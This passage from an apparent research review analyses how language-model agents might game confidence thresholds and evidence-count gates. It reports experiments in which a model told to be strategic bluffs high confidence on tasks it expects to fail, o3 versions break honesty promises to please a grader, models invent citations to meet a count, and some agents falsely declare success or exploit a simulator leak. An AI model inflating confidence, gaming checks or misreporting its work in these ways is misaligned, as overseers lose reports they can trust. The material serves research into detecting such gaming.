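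The result is correct, but it would be hard to use with language models because the operator has to know B/w, and nobody sets that number deliberately when it comes from training. If the agent has no stake in acceptance, a gate at 0.70 blocks honest outputs between 0.40 and 0.70 that the principal should have approved. There also has to be room to set the gate above the threshold. An operator who needs outputs with at least a 0.80 chance of being right from the agent in the table would have to set the gate at 1.00. If the bonus were any larger, agents with beliefs below 0.80 would report 1.00 too, and no gate on a Brier-scored report would separate them from agents with beliefs of 0.80 or above. Finally, correct screening doesn't help anyone else who reads the reports, such as a reviewer who takes 0.70 at face value.

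### When the gate decides what gets graded

The derivation above assumed that someone eventually grades every answer. In practice, an operator may grade only accepted outputs, because a refund that an agent proposed but never issued has no outcome to check. Proper scoring then no longer ensures that honest reporting is the best strategy, even without a bonus for acceptance.

Suppose a blocked output scores 0 and an accepted one scores 1 minus the squared error. An accepted output then never scores worse than a blocked one. With the gate at 0.80, an agent with a belief of 0.30 scores 0 if it reports honestly and expects 0.54 if it reports 0.80. Now suppose the operator drops the 1, so an accepted output scores minus the squared error. It can then score at most 0, and an agent with a belief of 0.90 does better by reporting 0.79 and being blocked. Adding or removing a constant doesn't change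 the agent's incentives when every forecast is scored, but with this gate, removing it turns an incentive to overstate into an incentive to understate.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give an example in which the expert doesn't care what the decision maker chooses. A company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever is more likely to make a profit, and it pays experts for improving on the current forecasts of 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. An expert knows that solar's chance is 1/3 and agrees with the forecast for wind. If the expert reports this honestly, the company invests in wind, nobody finds out how solar would have done, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast was already right. If the expert lowers solar to 1/3 but also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, the worse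 option, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. Chen and colleagues credit the underlying observation to Othman and Sandholm (2010).

Chen and colleagues prove that an expert has a strict incentive to be honest in this setting only if the decision maker takes every available action with some probability. For a gate, that would mean occasionally ignoring the scores, by accepting outputs with low ones and blocking outputs with high ones. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes an exception. If several agents report at once without seeing one another's reports, none of them can be sure what the decision will be, and that uncertainty can take the place of randomisation.

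Gates on answers are easier to deal with than investments, because a blocked answer still exists and an operator can pay someone to grade it. Gates on actions have the same problem as investments, since a blocked action has no outcome to grade. Accepting some reports at random doesn't remove a bonus for passing, so an agent that benefits from passing still has a reason to overstate its confidence.

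### The Confidence Game

Arghal and colleagues study an agent restrained only by its reputation. A user faces a series of tasks, and the agent earns a fee each time she delegates one, whether or not it succeeds. The agent knows whether each task is easy or hard for it, and it reports high or low confidence. Honest agents always report the truth, while strategic agents report whatever earns the most fees over time. Agents also differ in ability, and more capable agents find more of the tasks easy. The user doesn't know how honest or capable an agent is, and she learns whether it would have succeeded at a task only if she delegates it. She allows for possible bluffs, then applies the threshold derived earlier.

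The theorems cover a game of two periods. In the last period, a strategic agent has no future delegation to lose, so if the user delegates on high reports, it reports high on every task. The user may still delegate. Suppose that half the tasks are easy, that easy tasks succeed 90% of the time and hard ones 20%, and that her threshold is 70%. If 60% of agents are honest, then out of 100 tasks she sees 50 high reports on easy tasks and 20 bluffs on hard ones. On average, 49 of these 70 tasks succeed, which exactly meets her threshold. If more than 60% of agents are honest, delegating on a high report is worthwhile even though every strategic agent bluffs on hard tasks.

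Strategic agents don't report honestly in the first period either. If the user expected all agents to be honest, she would attribute a failure after a high report to bad luck, since even easy tasks sometimes fail. Bluffing then wouldn't hurt an agent's reputation, so a strategic agent would bluff. Honest reporting is therefore not an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies that no player gains by abandoning.

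How much the agent inflates its reports depends on how well its reputation would survive. Suppose a user delegates only on high reports, and starts with enough trust to do so even if all strategic agents bluff by reporting high on hard tasks. If she would still trust the agent after a failure, it bluffs on every hard task, however much it values future fees. If a success would preserve her trust but a failure would destroy it, the agent weighs the fee it can earn now against the chance of losing the next one. When hard tasks succeed 20% of the time, a bluff fails 80% of the time, so the agent bluffs on every hard task if the current fee matters to it more than 0.8 times as much as the next. If the current fee matters less than that, it bluffs on only some of them. It can't stop entirely, because the user would then go back to treating failures as bad luck. An agent that would lose her trust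 after any delegated task, even a success, bluffs on every hard task if it values the current fee more than the next one, and on only some otherwise.

When a user has more trust in the agent's honesty or ability, the rate of partial inflation rises, because the user attributes more failures to chance. Greater patience changes how often the user forgives a failure, but it doesn't lower the rate of inflation as long as inflation remains partial.

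Concern for reputation can also give an agent a reason to report low. When all strategic agents bluff, an agent that admits a task is hard reveals that it is honest, although it also looks less able. Reporting low on an easy task helps an agent only in the unusual case where the user treats a low report as at least as good a sign of an easy task as a high one. Honest agents report high on easy tasks, so strategic agents can reverse the meaning of the reports only if the user believes that fewer than half of agents are honest. In these equilibria, the strategic agent reports low on every easy task and high on some hard ones, so under-reporting never occurs without over-reporting.

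A fixed gate restrains the agent less than this user does, because it applies the same threshold after ten failures as after none. The agent is then in the same position as one whose reputation survives anything, and its best response is to inflate fully. An operator who reviews failures and can withdraw the agent restores some restraint. The theoretical model allows only two possible reports, so it can't predict whether inflated reports would bunch at a threshold. It also assumes that the agent pursues fees. When Arghal and colleagues gave a language model that role, it inflated its reports too, though less than the theory predicts.

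### Persuasion without false reports

Outputs can collect at a threshold even when every report is accurate. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, consider a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run but must report its result truthfully. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty, and an investigation that always found the truth would lead to the conviction of only those defendants. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones, which is 60% of all defendants. Half of that 60% are guilty, which just meets the judge's threshold, so she convicts them all. She knows how the investigation works and can't do better by ignoring it.

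A developer who chooses how an agent scores its outputs is in a similar position to the prosecutor. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, the gate passes answers scored 0.80 or higher, and the developer has a method that can tell right answers from wrong ones. If the scores simply reported what the method found, 60 answers would pass. The developer can get 75 through by scoring all 60 right answers and 15 of the wrong ones at 0.80, and the remaining 25 wrong answers at 0. These scores are perfectly calibrated, since 60 of the 75 answers marked 0.80 are right.

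Real developers can't separate right answers from wrong ones so cleanly, but they can still mix surer answers with less sure ones until the group just passes. Unlike in the Brier example, where answers marked 0.80 were right only 70% of the time, the scores here cluster at the gate without overstating accuracy. The operator loses discrimination instead. An audit of the accepted answers would find the promised 80% accuracy, but the auditor couldn't tell from the scores that the developer could have screened out the 15 mistakes.

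## Experiments on whether language models inflate their confidence

Language models raise their stated confidence when a prompt rewards them for being trusted. It is much less clear whether they do so without such a reward. Arghal and colleagues ran the fullest test with a reward, giving a language model the agent's role in the Confidence Game.

### A model told to be strategic

The model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025. In the simpler version of the experiment, it had no task to perform. The prompt stated its true chance of success, 0.85 for an easy task or 0.15 for a hard one, and the model chose which of the two numbers to report to the user. In each of two rounds, it earned a fee of 0.10 if the user delegated. Success was worth 1.00 to the user, and doing the work herself cost 0.50, so her threshold for delegating was 0.60. Because the prompt gave the model its true chance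 of success, a false report couldn't be a mistake about its own ability.

The prompt also described the model as "STRATEGIC and HIGH-ABILITY", with the note that a strategic agent's signal "need not match its true probability, in either direction". The model had to estimate each signal's payoff in each round, then pick the signal with the higher total.

Arghal and colleagues varied how strongly the user believed that the agent was honest and that it was capable. Each belief took five values from 0.1 to 0.9, giving 25 combinations. They tested each combination with four discount values (0.05, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.65), which set how much the current fee counted relative to the next one. They gave the model 20 easy and 20 hard tasks in each of the resulting 100 conditions, and it produced 3,999 valid reports out of 4,000.

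The model claimed high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks and on 56% of the hard ones, despite having information that it would probably fail the hard ones. The bluffing rate was at least 50% in 75 of the 100 combinations and peaked at 90%.

The model still bluffed less than the theory predicts. In 16 of the belief states, the user trusts the agent enough to delegate on a high report even if every strategic agent bluffs. At the highest discount value, the agent's best strategy in these states is to bluff on every hard task, but the model bluffed only 72% of the time. Reluctance to mislead doesn't seem to be the main reason, since the model sent the signal with the higher estimated total 95% of the time when its totals for the two signals differed. However, it underestimated how often the user would accept a high report. In cases where she was certain to accept, the payoffs it wrote down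 implied an average acceptance rate of only 68%.

The bluffing rate depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, ranging from 56% to 86% across five versions. The headline figure is the lowest of the five. Arghal and colleagues discarded the results of a sixth version, which gave the payoffs but said little about the user. Under that prompt, the model often assumed that a dishonest agent must report the opposite of the truth, and it called easy tasks hard.

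### The same game with real questions

A deployed agent has to estimate its own chance of being right, so in the other version of the experiment the same model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions from SuperGPQA, a benchmark with up to ten options per question. The comparison covers 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 different questions. In each pair, the model gave one answer with a plain request for its confidence and the other inside the game, where its confidence was the signal to the user.

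| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Mean stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Mean confidence when right minus mean confidence when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Share of reports at 0.90 or above | 69% | 73% |
| Accuracy of those reports | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, but inflation accounts for only about a third of the increase, since stated confidence rose by 0.035 while accuracy fell by 0.061. Arghal and colleagues couldn't establish why the model answered worse inside the game. Accuracy still fell when they shortened the prompt, raised the output length limit, or removed the instruction to reason about the user.

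An average rise of 0.035 looks small beside the 0.218 that Zhou and colleagues found in the payoff experiment described earlier. One reason may be that this model had little room to go higher, since 69% of its plain reports were already at 0.90 or above. Reports that started lower moved more. Among questions with plain confidence below 0.60, 65% of the in-game reports were at 0.60 or above. Some of these would probably have risen anyway, because this group includes only questions with a low first report and the model's answers vary from run to run. Asking the plain question twice would show how many.

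The loss of discrimination would harm a gate more than the rise in confidence. A gate at 0.90 would accept about as many answers in the game as outside it, but the share of accepted answers that were wrong would rise from 13% to 26%.

The inflated reports were also well above the user's threshold. The model could have worked out from the prompt that she would delegate above 0.60, but 56% of its in-game reports were exactly 1.0. As in the earlier example without a Brier score, a larger overstatement carried no greater penalty than a smaller one, so a search for a surplus of reports just above the threshold could easily have missed this inflation.

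### What the bluffing costs the user

With the payoffs above, the user gets 0.50 from doing a task herself. Delegating gives her an average of 0.75 on an easy task and 0.05 on a hard one, so she gains 0.25 by delegating an easy task and loses 0.45 by delegating a hard one.

Suppose every agent is strategic, half of 100 tasks are easy, and agents bluff on 56% of the hard ones. A user who takes the reports at face value gains 12.5 on the 50 easy tasks and loses 12.6 on the 28 bluffs, which leaves her no better off than if she had no agent. Knowing about the bluffing doesn't help her, because only about 47 of the 78 tasks reported with high confidence succeed, and 60% is the success rate at which she is indifferent to delegating.

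Arghal and colleagues did this calculation for all the belief states, with honest agents included. A user who believed every report lost 68% of what she would have gained from delegating to honest agents. Lost information accounted for 71% of that loss, and even a user who knew exactly how often the agent bluffed couldn't recover it. This share rose with the user's trust in the agent, reaching 95% when she thought it 90% likely to be honest.

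These figures combine the model's measured reports with an idealised user, since nobody played the user's part. They assume that strategic agents bluff on every hard task in the second round, where two-thirds of the loss occurs. They also apply the bluffing rate of a "high-ability" agent to every strategic agent, although in a partial retest the model bluffed 11 percentage points less often when told that its ability was low. Both assumptions could overstate the loss. The 68% figure could also be too low, because it comes from the prompt that produced the least bluffing. The prompt that produced the most harmful reports gave a loss of 85%.

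### What a stated revenue motive can show

The model exaggerated after the prompt gave it a role in which honesty was optional, which doesn't show much about how it behaves outside that role. A person asked to play a pushy salesman in a training exercise would also exaggerate, whether or not they do so at work.

The experiment still supports one premise of the incentive argument, that an agent can change its report without changing its answer, because the model changed its report while knowing the true probability. The payoffs also had their own effect. The bluffing rate rose by about 15 percentage points between the lowest and highest discount values, although the model's role was "strategic" throughout.

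But the experiment can't show that deployed agents gain from acceptance, because the gain came from the prompt. Few operators tell an agent that it earns a fee or that its reports needn't be true. A better test of ordinary deployment would keep the fee and leave out the word "strategic", or tell the agent to be honest and see whether the fee still changed its reports. The findings apply more directly to agents whose vendor charges for each completed task and writes the system prompt. Arghal and colleagues point out that a provider could increase the distortion through instructions the user never sees.

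### Confidence that absorbs the threshold

Other researchers have given models a threshold without rewarding them for clearing it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) put the same 1,000 factual questions to GPT-4o under different instructions. In the first phase, it had to choose one of four answers. The researchers measured its confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen answer, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions.

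In the next phase, the model could abstain by choosing option 5. It abstained on 57% of the questions, and its choices suggested a confidence threshold of about 77% for answering. A further phase used the open model Gemma 3 27B to test whether confidence causes abstention. The researchers added patterns associated with low or high confidence to Gemma's internal activations, and its abstention rate moved between 66.5% and 7.0%.

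The final phase most resembles a confidence gate. The prompt told GPT-4o to rate its chance of being right without writing the number down, to answer if its confidence was above a stated threshold, and otherwise to choose option 5 and ask another model for help. The threshold ran from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. GPT-4o abstained more often when the threshold was higher (correlation 0.63) and less often when its first-phase confidence was higher (correlation −0.69).

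When Kumaran and colleagues instead used the confidence measured during the final phase, the correlation with confidence strengthened to −0.91 and the correlation with the threshold dropped to 0.11. The later confidence already reflected the instruction, so the threshold added little information beyond it.

This has a simpler explanation than the model adjusting its confidence to suit a gate. The final-phase confidence is the highest probability the model gives to any of the four real answers, and the probabilities of those answers and option 5 must add up to 1. Suppose the model gives its top answer 0.70 and the other three 0.30 between them. If a strict threshold leads it to put 0.60 on option 5, only 0.40 is left for the four answers. Split in the same proportions, that gives the top answer 0.28, even though the evidence for it is unchanged.

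The change is also in the opposite direction from gaming. An agent trying to clear a higher threshold would report more confidence, but here raising the threshold by 20 points increased the probability of abstaining by about 0.07. The model also gained nothing by answering. It was following an instruction, and the measurement reflected that. Experiments on gates therefore need to measure confidence before the model learns the threshold, or researchers may mistake this effect for distortion.

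The models also applied the thresholds loosely. GPT-4o abstained about half the time at a threshold of 46, even when its first-phase confidence was 80%. Gemma almost never abstained under the original prompt until the threshold reached 80, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best. Models that follow a stated threshold this loosely may also be unable to inflate their reported confidence to just above a threshold.

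### Penalties that leave the report unchanged

High stakes might also change a model's stated confidence, even when that confidence doesn't affect its score. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The prompt offered 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, deducted λ points for a wrong answer, with λ between 0.1 and 100, and asked for the model's confidence. As in the quiz described earlier, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above about 0.91 for a penalty of 10, or 0.99 for a penalty of 100.

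The questions came from GSM8K, the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. Stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose, and the models almost never abstained. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 0.67 under penalties of 10 or more, far too low to justify answering. Its decisions matched the best policy for its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Applying that policy to its stated confidence would have raised its score, divided by 1 + λ, from −0.54 to −0.09. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

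The hundredfold penalty didn't change the confidence that models reported, which is what the incentive argument predicts. The score depended only on whether the model answered and whether it was right, so an agent that cared only about points had no reason to change the number it stated. The result is more useful as a control. Large stakes alone didn't shift stated confidence, which makes it more likely that the shifts in the Confidence Game came from rewarding the report itself. The two experiments used different models and questions, so the comparison is loose.

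Models don't ignore penalties in every experiment. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) offered models a series of contracts to accept or decline, and found that their choices were approximately rational given the chances of success they stated. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that models made nearly optimal decisions about when to escalate if they could think at length and the prompt set out the costs. It also found that a model's size and family don't predict the confidence at which it escalates, which differed by 38 percentage points between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini. An operator therefore can't assume that a model will respond to a gate the way a related model did.

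### Confidence as a sign of commitment

A model might also report high confidence because it has settled on its answer, whether or not it is rewarded for doing so. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this on eight models and four benchmarks. Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence, with no mention of abstaining. Later it saw its answer again and chose either to show it to a fictitious user or to say "I don't know". Neither choice was rewarded.

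Stated confidence predicted whether the model would stand by its answer considerably better than it predicted whether the answer was right. If it were mainly an estimate of correctness, it should predict both about equally well. Over 46 combinations of model, benchmark, prompt and rating scale, the AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the model's decision than for correctness. For confidence computed from token probabilities, the average difference was close to zero.

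The rating and the decision could agree with each other better than either agrees with the facts simply because they come from the same model. Kumaran tried to rule out this explanation in the four models that answer without extended reasoning. He removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities, the better guide to correctness in those models, could predict. The remainder still predicted whether the model would abstain (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than chance (median AUROC 0.49).

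This doesn't fully answer the sceptic. A random error could lead a model to rate an answer too low and later to abstain. The remainder would then predict abstention without being a separate signal of commitment. Either way, part of stated confidence affects what the model does but is unrelated to whether it is right.

Evidence from inside the models supports the idea of commitment. In Gemma 4 31B, a simple classifier trained on the activations just after the answer predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later abstain, before the model had seen any mention of abstaining. A similar classifier that predicted whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66. Changing the activations along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained.

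Discussion among agents seems to have a similar effect. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that stated confidence rose during deliberation by about 10 points when the group ended up wrong and by about 6 when it ended up right. Agents also became more confident after switching to a wrong answer. These increases occurred without a confidence threshold, so agents that debate before reporting to a pipeline may state high confidence for reasons unrelated to its threshold.

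Under the commitment explanation, an agent that submits a finished patch has already committed to it, so its confidence should be high with or without a gate, and moving the threshold should have no effect. The incentive argument instead predicts that the agent's reported confidence should rise when acceptance starts to depend on it.

The experiments with payoffs favour incentives over commitment to an answer as the explanation for inflated confidence. Zhou and colleagues kept the answer and the evidence fixed, and reported confidence still rose when selection depended on it. In the simpler version of the Confidence Game, the model bluffed on more than half of the hard tasks even though it had no answer to commit to, so commitment can't explain that result. Commitment is the more natural explanation for high reported confidence when a pipeline's prompt offers no reward for acceptance, which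 is probably the case in most pipelines.

Both explanations can be true if a payoff makes a model more willing to stand by its answer and this raises its stated confidence. A researcher could test this by asking the model, in runs with and without a gate, how confident it is and whether it would show the answer to a user. If the gate raised confidence among answers the model was equally willing to show, commitment to the answer would not fully explain the increase.

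### How training could produce inflation

A model may overstate its confidence even without a payoff in its prompt if training has already taught it to sound sure. This worry began with training on human preferences, where the reward models described earlier penalised hedged prose, though not necessarily low numerical confidence. Arghal and colleagues cite studies from 2023 onwards that link such training to flattery and manipulation.

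*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) identifies a different problem: most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". With a 20% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns none, so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing. Wang and colleagues link their result to this argument, and it would explain why their models kept answering even when wrong answers were heavily penalized.

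Accuracy-only grading rewards guessing, which differs from inflating confidence because a model can guess and still honestly report a confidence of 0.20. But if stated confidence partly depends on commitment to an answer, as Kumaran's results suggest, training a model to commit to every answer might also raise its stated confidence. Kumaran also suggests that current training may reward signals of confidence without tying them to correctness, but his experiments don't test this.

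Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to work out what its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

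| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it thought the grader wanted. The model in the Confidence Game experiments, gpt-oss-120b, showed the same effect as o3. Even without special training, it shifted its behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points towards what it thought the grader wanted. After training that rewarded cheating on tests, the shift was 86 points.

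Højmark and colleagues used documents to convey the grader's preference instead of stating it in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise a test and do what it thought the evaluator wanted. The Confidence Game prompt has this weakness, since a model told that it is "STRATEGIC" may be acting as it thinks the evaluator wants.

These results are relevant to the most doubtful premise of the incentive argument, that the agent gains something when a gate accepts its output. A model that has learned to satisfy graders may act as if it gains from acceptance. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor during deployment as a kind of grader, and a model could easily treat a confidence gate the same way. It might then overstate its confidence to pass a gate that was never part of its training.

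The same tendency could also make reports more honest. When the documents described a grader that rewards honesty, the late version broke its promise less often than the early one. A model that believed graders check its confidence against its accuracy might report carefully for the same reason. The experiments didn't involve confidence reports, and the o3 versions were not the ones that OpenAI released, so the results don't show how a current model would respond to a confidence threshold. Researchers could test this directly with the same method by having one copy of a model read that graders reward clearing a threshold and another read that they reward accurate probabilities, then comparing the confidence each reports.

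### Deployed pipelines

A limited search of research preprints found no study of confidence reports around a gate in a deployed pipeline. Companies may have done such work without publishing it, or published it elsewhere. Quorum's replay of its code-review runs, described earlier, measured how many findings each threshold would have removed, but not whether the threshold changed the agents' scores.

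The necessary records probably exist. An operator who logged an agent's reported confidence before introducing a gate could compare those reports with later ones, provided that the model, prompt and mix of tasks stayed the same. The operator would also need to know whether the agent could find out about the gate from its prompt, the pipeline's code or messages telling it to try again, because an agent unaware of the gate couldn't respond to it during a run.

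## Gates that count evidence

Some pipelines ask an agent for evidence instead of a probability. The gate might open once the agent has listed three sources or passed ten tests, or once four of five runs agree. An evidence count looks harder to fake than stated confidence. An agent can raise its stated confidence from 0.75 to 0.85 by typing a different number, but to get from two sources to three it has to produce another source, which anyone can look up.

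Counting also makes statistical sense if the sources are independent. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each source is right about such claims 80% of the time. One source in favour makes the claim 80% likely. Three independent sources in favour make it more than 98% likely, because they would rarely all make the same mistake. But a gate that only counts sources doesn't check whether they are independent, relevant or even real, so an agent that gains from passing can add whichever sources are easiest to find.

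### Sources with a common origin

If three news articles rewrite the same press release, they are all wrong whenever it is, and the claim is still only 80% likely. Most sources are neither copies nor fully independent. If n sources have errors that are equally correlated with one another, with correlation ρ, the effective number of independent sources is

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the effective number of sources from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent sources divides the variance of a single source by n. A correlation of ρ between each pair multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The effective number is how many independent sources would give the same variance.

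| Sources required | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.10 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |

Five sources with a correlation ρ of 0.5 provide about as much evidence as 1.7 independent ones. Requiring ten instead of five adds little, because the effective number of independent sources can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

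Correlations this high are common among language models. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.52 between the judgements of five models, which together provided as much evidence as 1.6 independent judgements. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between the errors of AI trading signals, so three signals provided as much evidence as 1.03 independent ones.

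Even unanimous agreement can mislead. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how one sentence relates to another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. The study treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Those people were sometimes closely divided, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings.

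*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out that the effective number doesn't by itself determine how accurate a majority is. Suppose each source is right 70% of the time. Half the time all the sources copy a single origin, and otherwise they are independent, which gives a correlation of 0.5. A majority of five sources is right 77% of the time and a majority of a thousand 85%, although the effective number stays below 2 in both cases. The majority of a thousand is still wrong 15% of the time because the sources sometimes all copy an origin that is wrong, and adding more sources of the same kind can't remove these errors. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this limit.

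Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, show that correlated errors can also change how many approvals a gate should require to minimise expected loss. Before requiring four out of five agents to agree, an operator should therefore measure how often the agents make the same mistakes.

### Weak items and split findings

A source can be real and on topic without supporting the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models research questions and a web search tool, then checked the citations in the models' reports. For the 11 frontier models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to relevant pages, but only 39–77% of citations supported the facts attached to them. GPT-5.4's links always worked and 94% were relevant, yet only 48% of its citations supported the claim. At that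 rate, a claim with three citations would pass a gate that requires three sources, even though only about 1.4 of them would support it on average.

The checking method may have been too harsh. When a citation came at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, though the model may have cited the source for only some of them.

When Onweller and colleagues let models search more by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the cited pages were still relevant. A gate that requires more sources might have a similar effect, but this experiment varied the amount of searching, not the number of sources required.

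Models also tend to cite whatever sources they are given. In a pilot for *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models given 30 papers and no citation limit cited 22 to 27 of them. For such models, the citation count mostly measures how many papers the pipeline supplied.

An agent can also present one finding as several. A clinical trial that found fewer deaths, shorter hospital stays and fewer readmissions gives an agent three pieces of evidence to list, but one flaw in how the trial assigned patients could undermine them all. Likewise, ten passed tests are little more evidence than one if they all run the same line of code.

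A source count can also be too low, so a gate that relies on it could block a well-supported claim because an agent left out the citation. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced citation errors through research systems in which several agents pass notes to one another. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports arose in the agent that assembled the report. About 31% of that agent's errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source the agent had relied on.

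### Invented references

Without web access, models often make references up. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed a reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it. In 55% of responses, the reference matched no paper in any of four large indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, at 10%, largely because it declined to answer 52% of the time. Of the references it gave, 21% were invented. A gate that requires a reference would accept these invented ones but block a response in which the model honestly declined to give one.

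Search tools reduce the problem but don't remove it. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* that 3–13% of the web addresses cited by ten systems had probably never existed. The rate was 10.7% for two "deep research" agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, and 4.8% for eight simpler systems with search. Google's agent gave 113 links per question, of which 13.3% were invented, while OpenAI's gave 41, of which 3.5% were, so the number of links was a poor guide to their quality. In a separate test on three models, a link-checking tool cut the share of dead links to below 1%. Invented links are therefore one of the easier failures to fix, but a working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

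*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) reports the closest test of a count requirement. Twelve open models answered 900 questions with and without a request for at least two academic citations. Among the nine models further trained to follow instructions, the request raised the share of answers containing an invented citation from 34% to 74%. A request for a longer answer that didn't mention citations raised it only to 45%. The other three were base models, trained only to predict text. They invented fewer citations when asked for them, but they rarely cited anything.

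Some of this increase occurs because an answer with more citations has more chances to include a fake one. Adjusting for the number of citations made the effect much smaller, but it remained clear. Naboulsi also trained a simple scorer that used surface features of citations, such as how many there were, but not whether the citations existed. In a comparison of one model's base and final versions, the scorer rated the final version's answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

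Naboulsi concludes that the models may have learned to invent citations because training rewarded it, but that ordinary instruction-following could also explain the results. The study involved no gate, and the models gained nothing by complying. But a pipeline that returns an answer with the message "at least two citations required" makes a similar request, so it could lead to more invented citations under either explanation. Training can reward the quality of citations rather than their quantity. In *DR Tulu* (2025), the research agent's citation reward depends on whether the cited passages exist, are relevant and support each claim.

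### Passed checks

A gate that counts passed checks is only as reliable as those checks, and an agent's own report of success is an unreliable check. In *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 30 models design drones for simulated missions, with a required survival rate for each scenario. In 39 sessions, the agent declared success although its design fell clearly short of that rate. For example, before seeing its result, GLM-4.7 announced that it expected to beat the 75% threshold, but its design's survival rate was 50.1%. Such cases made up less than 2% of sessions, but a pipeline could catch them all by checking the survival rate instead of the agent's closing statement.

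Measured results can also mislead. Before the researchers fixed a leak in the simulator, some agents found the hidden scenario name, which revealed the trap in that scenario. On those trials, access to the name raised drone survival by an average of 18.5 percentage points. The designs did score higher, but their scores were no longer evidence that the agents could work out the answer from experiments.

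### Stopping at the required number

Optional stopping is the form of p-hacking in which researchers keep collecting data until a result is significant. If there is no real effect, testing five times at equal intervals raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. An agent that searches until it has three supporting sources follows a similar rule, but its threshold is much easier to reach. Unfavourable results make significance harder to reach because the test uses all the data collected so far, but they never reduce a count of supporting sources.

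Suppose a claim is false, but each source the agent reads has an independent 20% chance of supporting it. The chance that the first three sources all support the claim is 0.8%. If the agent can read up to 20 sources, the chance of finding three that support it is 79%. With no limit, the agent always finds three, after reading 15 sources on average. If the gate instead required three more supporting sources than opposing ones, the claim would pass only 1.6% of the time, even with an unlimited search.

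What the agent leaves out is a bigger problem than when it stops. If the claim were true and 80% of sources supported it, the agent would need to read about four sources to find three in favour. Anyone who saw the whole search could distinguish this from a search that found only three supporting sources out of 15, but the gate receives just the three supporting sources in both cases.

Clustering at the threshold is even weaker evidence of gaming when a gate counts evidence than when it uses stated confidence, because further searches take time and money and honest agents will often stop at exactly three sources. This is a problem for the statistical tests described later.

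### When evidence changes the agent's own decision

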